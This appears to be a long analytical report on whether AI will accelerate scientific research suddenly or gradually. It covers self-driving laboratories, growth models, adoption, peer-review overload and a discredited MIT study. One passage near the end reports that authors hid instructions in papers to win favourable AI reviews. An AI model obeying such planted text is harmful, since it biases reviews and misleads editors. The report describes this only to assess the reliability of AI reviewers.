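Several companies are building laboratories on the assumption that AI needs experiments to speed up science. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, co-founded one of them, Periodic Labs, which works on new materials. The company called intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" in its launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). In an interview covered by 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus said that without a way to test its ideas, even a superintelligent system that knew everything people know could only go on thinking. Soon after the company's small laboratory started up, its scientists had more data than they could understand and asked for help.

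Lila Sciences, which works across biology, chemistry and materials, makes a broader claim. In *The scientific sprint*, Brodsky quotes its co-founder Geoffrey von Maltzahn, who defines scientific superintelligence as surpassing human intelligence "at every step of the process" of science. The company's *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* predicts what this report calls a gain in throughput: discovery will speed up because, in effect, many more scientists will work on each problem, not because individual scientists will get faster.

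These founders are selling what they forecast, and it is hard to tell from their results so far how much faster research has become. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with an autonomous laboratory, asked an OpenAI model to design recipes for making a protein outside living cells. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), the system ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. The paper reporting these results had not passed peer review, and Ginkgo's founders stressed that people still have to supply the questions and constraints. We can't say how much faster the research was because we don't know how long people would have needed to find the same saving.

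### Late gains and general agents

There are five arguments for expecting a jump. One is the order effect described earlier, in which robots speed up a project far more once AI has made the thinking take almost no time.

The argument is plausible, but it establishes how large the gain is, not how suddenly it comes. In the 100-day project, robots sped up the work by a further 8.4x once AI had sped up the thinking. That is a jump if the robots arrive within a year. If bench time instead halves every two years, the same gain takes about nine years, which is extremely fast but continuous growth averaging 26% a year.

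An individual laboratory may well speed up suddenly. *Must Go Faster* (Ball, 2026) quotes the chemist Alan Aspuru-Guzik, who said in 2023 that a self-driving laboratory takes years to build but is "like a Ferrari" once it is on. But the laboratories in a field will switch on in different years, so the field as a whole may speed up more gradually.

A general agent might solve this timing problem. Older tools each sped up one stage of research, since a DNA sequencer can't plan an experiment or write a paper. A single AI model can now help with reading, planning, analysis, writing and the control of instruments. If one model could do all of these well, releasing a better version would immediately speed up all of them in every laboratory that used it. Speeding up the stages together matters because a project gains little until most of its stages are fast. In a project with five equally long stages,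 making one stage ten times faster speeds up the project 1.2x. Doing the same for four stages gives 3.6x, and for all five, 10x.

To produce a jump, the model has to become good enough at every stage of research at about the same time, and it is unclear whether that will happen. It also needs robots for the physical work. Fedus's account offers some support for a jump, because the bottleneck at Periodic moved from experiments to understanding the data, and a better model can ease that kind of bottleneck quickly. But new models appear every few months, each somewhat better than the last, so even a general agent would speed up research in many modest steps unless some part of the work changes abruptly once the agent passes a certain level of ability.

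### When a laboratory can run unattended

Reliability may be such a threshold. Suppose a protocol has 100 steps, any failed step ruins the run, and failures are independent. If each step works 99% of the time, the run succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). If each step works 99.9% of the time, the run succeeds 90% of the time.

When only 37% of runs succeed, someone has to stay within reach to fix the robots, as the graduate students in Sisson's report do from bed. At a 90% success rate, the staff can go home and leave the laboratory running 168 hours a week instead of 40. The higher success rate makes almost 2.5 times as many runs succeed, and the longer hours multiply the number of runs by 4.2. Together they could raise a robot's weekly output about tenfold, or less if people already rescue many of the failed runs. One person could also look after many more robots.

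The effect is stronger in longer chains of work:

| Steps in a row | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A self-driving laboratory that runs ten of these protocols in sequence, each depending on the one before, must complete 1,000 steps. With a 99% success rate per step, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, so nobody would try it without supervision. At 99.99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time, which would make such runs routine.

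However, the same table shows why a whole field would not cross the threshold at once. Ten-step protocols reach 90% success when each step is 99% reliable, but 100-step protocols need 99.9% and 1,000-step protocols 99.99%. If engineers halved the failure rate every year, ten-step protocols would reach 90% success almost seven years before 1,000-step protocols. Real protocols come in many lengths, so the share that can run unattended would rise steadily over those years. Even a single 100-step protocol would take about four and a half years to go from 10% success to 90% at this pace.

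The smoothing would be weaker if the improvement came from software that notices a failed step and repeats it. With perfect detection, a second try reduces a 1% failure rate to 0.01%, and the 100-step protocol then succeeds 99% of the time on the same robot. An update like this could reach thousands of robots running protocols of every length in the same month. But it would only help with steps that a robot can repeat, such as reading a plate. A robot can't revive dead cells or recover a spilled sample. The reliability argument therefore supports a sudden jump mainly in laboratories whose usual failures are easy to detect and undo.

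The agents that plan the work also have to be reliable. Amodei's 2026 essay cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. If errors are equally likely at any moment, it would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about 36 minutes. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but under the same assumption, a model would need 50% reliability on tasks of about 260 hours to finish a 40-hour week of work 90% of the time.

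### A backlog of untested ideas

AI systems already propose far more candidates than laboratories can test. Radical AI, a New York materials company, screens billions of compositions by computer but can make only a little over 25 alloys a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*). At 25 a day, making a million shortlisted alloys would take about 110 years. If many of the untested candidates are good, and robots suddenly allow far more testing, discoveries that would have taken years could arrive almost at once.

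But as long as some candidates are waiting to be tested, the size of the backlog doesn't affect the number of discoveries per year, which equals the number of tests times the success rate. A jump in discoveries therefore needs a jump in testing, and the backlog only ensures that new robots will have candidates to test.

The success rate will probably fall as well, because sensible teams test their best candidates first. Suppose the top 1,000 candidates include 50 that work, and the next 9,000 include another 50. Testing ten times as many candidates then yields only twice as many discoveries.

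Amodei has a different backlog in mind, to which this objection doesn't apply. He suspects that anyone who could connect what biologists already know could make hundreds of major discoveries, much as CRISPR was described in the literature before anyone used it for gene editing. Finding these discoveries depends more on reading than on lab robots, so millions of AI biologists could start immediately. If he is right, they would produce a burst of new ideas, which would fade once the overlooked connections ran out unless new experiments kept supplying more. Confirming the ideas would still take laboratory time.

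### Redesigning research around the constraint

When one step is too slow, good researchers often look for a way to avoid it. A new method can remove time that could not be shortened under the old one. In the 36-month biomedical project described earlier, a method that avoided two of the three fixed months would raise the cap on the speed-up from 12x to 36x.

Amodei expects limits such as slow experiments to hold AI back at first, but he thinks AI will find more and more ways around them. AI biologists might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or invent better measuring tools. They might also learn more from each round of experiments and need fewer of them. If the enzyme team from the first section needed three five-day rounds instead of ten, it would finish in 15 days rather than 50. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that when thinking is abundant and experiments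 are scarce, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. Many are slow because the drugs have only a small benefit, which takes a huge number of patients to detect. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients, though they still need time to respond to it.

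A small version of this redesign is already under way at Ginkgo. Its co-founder Reshma Shetty says she used to rush the design of her experiments so she could finish the pipetting before going home. Now she spends longer on the design, and robots do the pipetting overnight (Riddle, 2026, *Researchers are building AI-powered robot labs. What does this mean for science?*).

Redesigning experiments can speed up research only if faster methods exist and people trust them. Researchers can't rely on a dish of cells in place of an animal until somebody has compared the two, and that comparison takes as long as the animal experiment. Each field would also find and check its own substitutes, with some fields doing so within a year and others much later. One new method could still suddenly speed up a single field, but across science as a whole, redesign is more likely to produce a large gain spread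 over a decade.

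## The case that acceleration will be gradual

People who expect gradual acceleration can accept that the eventual gain will be large, perhaps enormous. They don't expect the speed of research to jump from one year to the next, because each time AI takes over a task, progress is then limited by another task that machines still do badly.

### The day a machine takes over

Jones and Tonetti explain why automating a task need not cause a sudden jump. A firm switches to a machine once the machine is as cheap as the person doing the task, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people.

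Suppose a laboratory replaces a technician with a robot that costs the same per sample. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6% a year faster than people have at theirs. At that pace, after ten years the robot would process a sample for about 30% less than the technician. The laboratory would benefit a great deal, but the benefit would build up gradually over the decade.

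By the same estimates, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Yet American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* starts from this record. A passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Several of these also automated parts of research, and none changed the long-run growth rate. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones suggested that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may simply be the next one.

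He also gives two examples from AI. Self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a famous desert race in 2005. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans.

This history is weaker evidence about research than about income. Iyer points out in *Does AI speed up research?* that the number of researchers rose for decades while growth stayed the same and each researcher contributed less to it. A tool could have greatly sped up some fields without changing the trend in income.

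The break-even argument also works only if the cost of using machines approaches the cost of a person gradually. If a new AI model could suddenly do a hundred laboratory tasks at a tenth of a scientist's cost, the gain would arrive as fast as laboratories could adopt the model. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that productivity jumps when automation isn't smooth. But they assume smooth automation in their simulations of the future, so the gradual acceleration in their results comes partly from that assumption.

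### Automation feeds ideas, and ideas feed automation

In those simulations, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Output then rises, and research spending rises with it. This equation governs the flow of ideas:

Q̇ = q̄ · R^λ · Q^φ

Here Q is the stock of ideas, Q̇ is the number of new ideas per year, R is research spending and q̄ is a constant. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1, so doubling research spending doubles the number of new ideas per year. They set φ to −2, so once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same spending produces a quarter as many new ideas per year.

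They fit the rest of the model to American data. By their estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. For machines, they try two rates of improvement, one based on private business as a whole and the other on the computer industry.

| | Historical case | Computer-sector case |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
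| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060 if machines can eventually do every task |

A real economy would run short of land, energy or something else before income became infinite, so the equations stop describing it before that date. But the date still indicates when growth would become extremely fast.

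The second case is less gradual than it looks. From the first year, each new idea improves machines about 2.4 times as much as in the historical case, so growth starts at twice its actual rate. Jones and Tonetti describe this case as a break with the past, but they find that the explosion would still take about 40 years.

### Why the explosion waits for the last tasks

The delay comes from weak links, the tasks that hold back total output because machines can't do them. With σ at 0.3, output would be only about 3.6 times as large even if machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well. Growth would then fall back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. Output could grow without limit only if machines took over every task.

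Along the way, growth depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks disappear. While people's share of income is stable, the model gives

growth in income per person ≈ 0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Since 1950, x has averaged about 1.7%. With σ at 0.3, this adds 2.4 percentage points to growth, although a drag from other causes has cancelled some of it. The simulations let that drag fade. After that, growth of 10% a year would require machines to take over 6.7% of the remaining human tasks every year.

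Because x is a share of the work not yet automated, going from 80% automation to 90% adds as much as going from 90% to 95%. Each step halves the work left to people, which takes 41 years at the historical pace. The feedback through ideas shortens that time, but only gradually, because ideas get harder to find.

Jones and Tonetti also compare three long-run outcomes, in which machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the historical case, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so several decades of steady growth would be almost no evidence about whether an explosion was coming.

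### How much depends on σ and on ChatGPT

The model has a threshold. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. They offer this approximation, in which 3% is the growth of the whole economy, including population:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Other values of σ and x give quite different futures.

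| Share of remaining tasks taken over each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the historical estimate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computer sector) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The historical case is very close to the threshold. A fuller calculation gives it a Φ of 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but little of that rise would come this century. If σ is 0.5, the value the most direct study found for the typical research field, the same history would lead to an explosion. However, even with a Φ of about 2, well past the threshold, the explosion would be some 40 years away.

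The automation rates are less certain still. Nobody has a historical record of which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks per sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. They call this measurement "heroic". The printed instructions for car-making include a question about what fraction of farms had automated the task, apparently left over from the agriculture prompt. The whole model relies on machines improving faster than people, but if the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business might have improved only 0.1% a year faster, instead of 3.6%.

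The paper is still a draft, and its figures have changed. Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead over people at 5 percentage points a year or more in February 2026, and at 3 or more in March. Agrawal and colleagues report that an earlier version put income 19% above trend after 40 years, compared with 13% in the March version. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future*, summarises the February talk as predicting a 75-year delay before any explosive growth.

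In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast case reaches 13%, up from nearly 10% in the March version. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches this level by 2040 and that σ is now 0.2. The delay is still several decades after all these changes, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### The economy's growth and the speed of research

These results concern economic growth and are much weaker evidence about research speed. In the model, research uses the same mix of inputs as making cars or cutting hair, and it always gets the same share of output. Laboratories therefore can't automate before the rest of the economy does. If income in 2060 is 13% above trend, research spending is too. The number of new ideas that year is then at most 13% above trend, and probably less, because a larger stock of ideas makes new ones harder to find.

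The same assumption nearly rules out Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade. In the model, the stock of ideas now grows about 1% a year while the economy grows 3%. For ideas to grow steadily at ten times their current rate, the economy would have to grow about 30% a year. Amodei instead expects AI to speed up research first and the economy to follow.

The assumption is probably much too pessimistic for mathematics, where the work is nearly all cognitive. It may be too optimistic for biology, because laboratories have to wait on cells and patients, a delay most businesses never face. The logic of weak links therefore carries over to research, but the dates and growth rates do not.

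### Adoption takes longer than invention

The best-known argument about adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe three stages, each with its own speed limit: AI methods improve, people build useful products with them, and organisations slowly change how they work. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however quickly the methods improve.

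"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption of AI will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Similarly, a research group that uses an AI model to choose drug candidates can't know how far to trust the model until enough of the candidates have been tested in the laboratory.

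The argument that slow adoption will make acceleration gradual is partly about how discoveries are used, not how they are made. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new treatment delays the benefit, but it doesn't slow the research that produced it. Laboratories probably adopt new tools faster than hospitals, because they are smaller and employ people who like new tools. Slow adoption is therefore likely to make the gains more gradual mainly in drug development, where regulators and hospitals are part of the process, and least in computational fields.

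### Scarce judgment and scarce skill

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the lasting bottleneck is scientists' judgment, meaning their ability to tell which facts and possibilities matter, practically and ethically. Judgment matters most where data are sparse, because AI models have little to learn from there. Thirty known ideas can combine in more than a billion ways, and somebody has to decide which few deserve attention.

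A study of American judges illustrates how algorithms and people can divide the work of research. An algorithm could predict from a defendant's photograph whether the judge would order detention before trial, but nobody could tell which features of the face it was using. The researchers had an algorithm alter the photographs to make release more likely, then asked people to name the difference. People noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed or fuller, which turned the pattern the algorithm had found into a hypothesis that others could test.

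That example illustrates judgment well, but it is a poor guide to how long judgment will stay scarce, because AI may also learn to name what differs between two pictures. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, and they don't rule out that machines will acquire it later. Most of the biomedical researchers surveyed earlier did not see the need for human direction as much of a limit.

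Even if judgment stays scarce, it limits the size of the gain more than its timing. Suppose choosing questions and weighing results takes a tenth of a scientist's working time, and AI makes the rest instant. If laboratories could keep up, each scientist could then direct up to ten times as many projects, and that gain could arrive quickly.

The time scientists need to learn to use AI well is a better reason to expect gradual acceleration. Agrawal and colleagues divide scientists into ordinary ones and AI experts, and find that a better AI model adds more to research when more scientists are experts. If a new model doubles what experts produce and does nothing for anyone else, output rises by 10% in a field where 10% of scientists are experts and by 50% where half are. This partly answers the argument that a general agent would speed up every laboratory on the day of its release, because training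 people to use it takes years even if every laboratory gets it at once.

However, the need for expertise may shrink as systems do more by themselves, as in the protein-design sessions described earlier. Users would still need to recognise when the results are wrong, and that skill may take the longest to learn.

### The optimists reply

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the Jones and Tonetti model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist could have built it from familiar parts ten years ago. Coey proposes several changes to the model.

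His first suggested change to the model is to let research target bottlenecks. In the model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks, whereas a real company would spend its money on whichever task was holding it back. This is a serious omission, especially since Jones himself says that improving weak links brings high returns. More money would speed up the automation of many remaining tasks, but it would help much less where nobody yet knows how to build the machine.

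Coey also thinks AI would probably change the idea equation. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, φ should rise. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would lift Φ in the historical case from 0.95 to about 1.4, which could turn steady growth into an eventual explosion. The feedback would still be weaker than in the computer-sector case, where the explosion takes four decades.

Coey also suggests adding a separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Digital workers would relieve the shortage of human labour that holds back growth in the simulations, at least for tasks done on a computer, but they would need robots for other tasks. The last change is to let people and machines work on a task together, so that better machines also make people more productive at the tasks they keep. Coey does not estimate the effects of any of these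 changes, and he admits that suggesting them is far easier than building a model that includes them.

Jones and Tonetti's last weak links are jobs that they think people will still do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night or rewiring a renovated building. The Bayesian Investor blog disagrees, predicting that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires. It also predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

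As a rough estimate from the growth rule above, 30% growth means that machines take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. The work left to people would halve about every three and a half years, instead of every 41. The blog's main evidence is that AI has been completing increasingly long tasks on computers, a trend its author believes will carry over to physical work. Early results with dexterous robots offer some support, but tying shoelaces in a demonstration is much easier than running a cell-culture room unattended. Factories would also have to build enormous numbers of such robots within a few years.

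The blog's claim that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck holds only if everything else can expand quickly. The author expects new limits after 2030, such as energy, and σ would determine how much those limits slow research. In a laboratory, the next limit might be the time cells take to grow. Fixed time of this kind capped the 36-month biomedical project at a twelvefold speed-up.

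A twelvefold gain within a few years would still be a sudden jump, so the bottleneck argument alone can't rule one out. The case for gradual acceleration also requires that AI take over different tasks at different times, spread over a long period. History supports this for machines that each did one task, and it is consistent with how slowly skills and trust spread. The case is weakest for AI systems that learn many tasks at once, which barely existed in the years that Jones and Tonetti measured.

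## The case that more research output need not mean faster progress

People who expect a jump and people who expect gradual gains both assume that a field progresses faster when it finishes more research. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), dispute this. They compare using AI to produce papers faster to adding lanes to a highway where the delay is at a toll booth, which brings more cars to the booth but doesn't get them through it any sooner.

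### More papers, steady progress

The number of papers published per year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Progress is much harder to measure, but Narayanan and Kapoor collect several measures that are flat or falling. For example, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s judged the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. All the measures have flaws. One index of "disruptive" papers doesn't count AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI system that predicts protein structures, as disruptive.

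Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort rose substantially across industries, products and firms while its productivity fell sharply. Keeping the density of computer chips doubling at a regular pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort on chips therefore had to grow more than 6% a year for roughly 45 years just to keep the pace of improvement constant.

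This shows that more effort need not mean faster progress, but it doesn't show that the growth in output is to blame. If problems are simply getting harder, extra effort from AI would help, because chips would have improved much more slowly without the 18-fold increase. Narayanan and Kapoor think harder problems explain only part of the slowdown, since new tools keep opening new fields with easy problems. They suspect that overproduction is also a cause. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows they fall back on well-known work, and unfamiliar ideas get less attention. Universities make this worse by rewarding the number of papers, which favours safe projects.

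Economists also disagree about whether research productivity has fallen. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who used four decades of data on American firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that ideas still help firms grow about as much. But the growth common to all firms, regardless of their research, declined. If this is right, AI could produce many more good ideas and still do little for the economy, for instance if ideas spread too slowly from leading firms to the rest.

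### What 41 million papers show

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how AI has affected science so far in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications largely matched those of experts who labelled a sample by hand.

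Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.8 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead a project after 7.3 years instead of 8.7.

To measure the range of topics, the team placed the papers in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.6% smaller range than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same earlier work also cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular topic without building on each other's work. The amount of available data best predicted where AI papers cluster.

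Comparing adopters with everyone else can't show that AI caused these differences. Scientists who take up a new method early may be more ambitious or better funded. The differences remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but a large grant, for example, could still have paid for both the AI work and the extra papers. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

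The definition of an AI user may also inflate the gap. In the career analysis, a scientist counts as a user if any of their papers used AI, so people who publish more have more chances to qualify. If AI made no difference and 0.75% of papers used it at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, and one with 10 papers would have a 7% chance.

The result on topics is also weaker than it sounds because it compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with what science would be without AI. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the other papers can still cover the topics that AI papers neglect. That would change if most research came to depend on AI. Most of the data also predate chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about AI research agents.

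### The preprint that MIT disowned

An experiment inside a company could give better evidence. Economists thought for a few months that they had one, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has since said that the study's data cannot be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted the study in November 2024 as a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review. It described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company who had received an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, Toner-Rodgers claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

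The debate had lacked numbers like these, which measured the effect of AI from candidate materials through to products. They also looked realistic, since the gain shrank along the way. A witness cited the preprint in testimony to Congress the same month, and *Nature* highlighted it soon after.

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Dugan and Lahart, describes how the study was discredited. In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to two MIT professors who had championed it. He doubted that a company would keep such a valuable tool secret. The reporters also found that the number of research teams fell from 421 to 221 between two drafts five months apart. Corning and 3M, the only American materials companies Elkan knew of with as many scientists as the study described, both denied running the experiment.

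MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence" in the data or the truth of the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. Privacy rules prevent it from publishing the details of its review. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had the company's data and had faked only the agreement to use it.

The study's collapse shows how readily people accepted a precise figure that no outsider could check. Many of the speed-ups that AI companies and automated laboratories report also rest on private data, so they deserve similar caution until outsiders can test them. The collapse isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists.

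### Review as the toll booth

Journals are already struggling with the volume of papers. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports figures from Silverchair, which runs the submission system ScholarOne. Submissions rose 7% in 2025 to 3.86 million, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 33% higher than a year earlier. For every manuscript they accept, editors now reject 2.49 without sending them to reviewers, up from 1.69 in 2022. This reduces how much of the increase reaches reviewers. If editors sent the same share of submissions to reviewers as before, a 33% rise would leave a quarter less reviewing time per paper unless more people agreed to review.

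Finding reviewers is hard. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals and recruited 353. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) mentions one researcher who had eight of the conference's papers to review and another who had four.

WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* found a 42% rise in submissions since the release of ChatGPT. The writing has become worse, and the journal rejects most of the new papers. Cohen, in *AI is flooding peer review*, says that by February 2026 most submissions contained some AI-written text, and that papers with more of it were harder to read and more likely to be rejected. But hard-to-read papers can still be right, and weaker authors may use AI more.

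Reviewers use AI too. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews contained some AI text, and these reviews focused less on the data. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, 21% of 75,800 reviews came entirely from AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ*. Both estimates depend on detection software from the same company, Pangram Labs, so they are not independent.

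More output could slow a field down. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. Scientists in the field have time to build on 32 papers a year, and they can't tell in advance which published papers are sound. AI then triples submissions but increases the number of sound ones by only half.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and better reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 100 | 300 | 300 |
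| Sound submissions | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Unsound papers that pass review | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Published papers | 32 | 78 | 38 |
| Share of published papers that are sound | 50% | 31% | 64% |
| Sound papers that scientists build on | 16 | 10 | 20 |

The field publishes 24 sound papers instead of 16, yet scientists build on fewer of them. To prevent that decline, reviewers would have to cut the share of unsound papers they accept from 20% to about 9%. The argument depends on output growing faster than people's ability to sort it, and it can hold even if some of the research AI produces is good.

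### Better predictions from a wrong theory

Errors can also remain in published papers for years. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors from machine learning. They cite a survey of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that accurate predictions could prolong belief in wrong theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the paths of the planets. The Sun-centred theory won because it was much simpler, not because it predicted better. In a recent experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without capturing the law of gravity. This problem matters most in basic science, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in weather forecasting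 or materials synthesis, people mainly want the practical result.

### What an automated laboratory can't detect

Automated experiments can find only what a laboratory's instruments can make and measure. For example, software might redesign a piece of DNA so that bacteria produce more of a chemical. If one design produced a powerful new antibiotic that killed the bacteria, the software would record a yield of zero and avoid similar designs. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because he noticed that mould had killed his bacteria while he was studying something else.

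The laboratory in that example could have detected the dead bacteria, but often the necessary instrument doesn't exist yet. Hao and colleagues argue that major discoveries have mostly come from new ways of observing nature, whereas AI so far mainly helps scientists analyse data. The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions in five centuries that came from new tools and seven that came from new concepts. This is one person's count, but Amodei also thinks major discoveries are often tools.

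This argument is weaker for practical goals. A company that wants a higher-capacity battery already knows how to measure capacity, so faster experiments with existing instruments may be all it needs. Researchers who work by hand are also limited by their instruments, but they can improvise more easily than an automated laboratory can. Andre Geim first isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with adhesive tape, which nobody would have thought to include in an automated laboratory.

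### Can AI widen the toll booth?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which reposted Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objected that the essay is about the language models of mid-2025, while the leaders of AI companies are forecasting the effects of very different future systems. The objection is fair if the essay is used as a long-term forecast. If AI systems could read every paper, judge it and build on it, human attention would no longer limit the pace of progress. Today's problems would then be temporary, although they could last many years.

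AI reviewers would be part of such a change, but current ones are unreliable. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026, *Science News*) reports that some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to obtain favourable AI reviews, and that Pangram Labs found AI-written reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tended to give higher scores. Conferences have also started to hide instructions in papers to catch reviewers who break their rules on AI. Recht, in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, reports that ICML, another machine-learning conference, flagged about 800 reviews and rejected some 500 papers by the reviewers responsible.

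AI is more promising for finding specific errors than for judging whole papers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend such error-finding tools, and are developing tests for agents that reproduce published results. But an agent can only rerun what researchers release. Researchers promised to share data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers, but never did so for 93% of them.

Mathematics has a more reliable method in formal verification. Mathematicians or AI systems write a proof in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they no longer have to search a long proof for gaps. The method can't detect a contaminated cell culture in a biology experiment, and even in mathematics it doesn't produce understanding. The mathematician William Thurston recalled that after he proved the main theorems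 in one area, students stopped entering it. His proofs were hard to follow, and there seemed to be little credit left to earn. A burst of verified proofs from AI could have the same effect, unless AI also became good at explaining them.

AI agents could design new instruments as well as operate existing ones. Software could also flag any result that differs sharply from the prediction, which might have caught the imaginary antibiotic. But someone still has to build and calibrate each physical instrument, so new designs would speed up discovery only as fast as workshops and robots could turn them into working machines.

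## How much autonomous and cloud laboratories speed up experiments

Robots already run experiments in many laboratories, but published figures for how much faster they are differ widely. Sisson reports that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, runs its cycle of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical gain from self-driving laboratories at a factor of six. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a factor of about three for a DNA laboratory in Shanghai. These figures measure different things, and none measures the speed-up of a whole project.

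### Once around the loop

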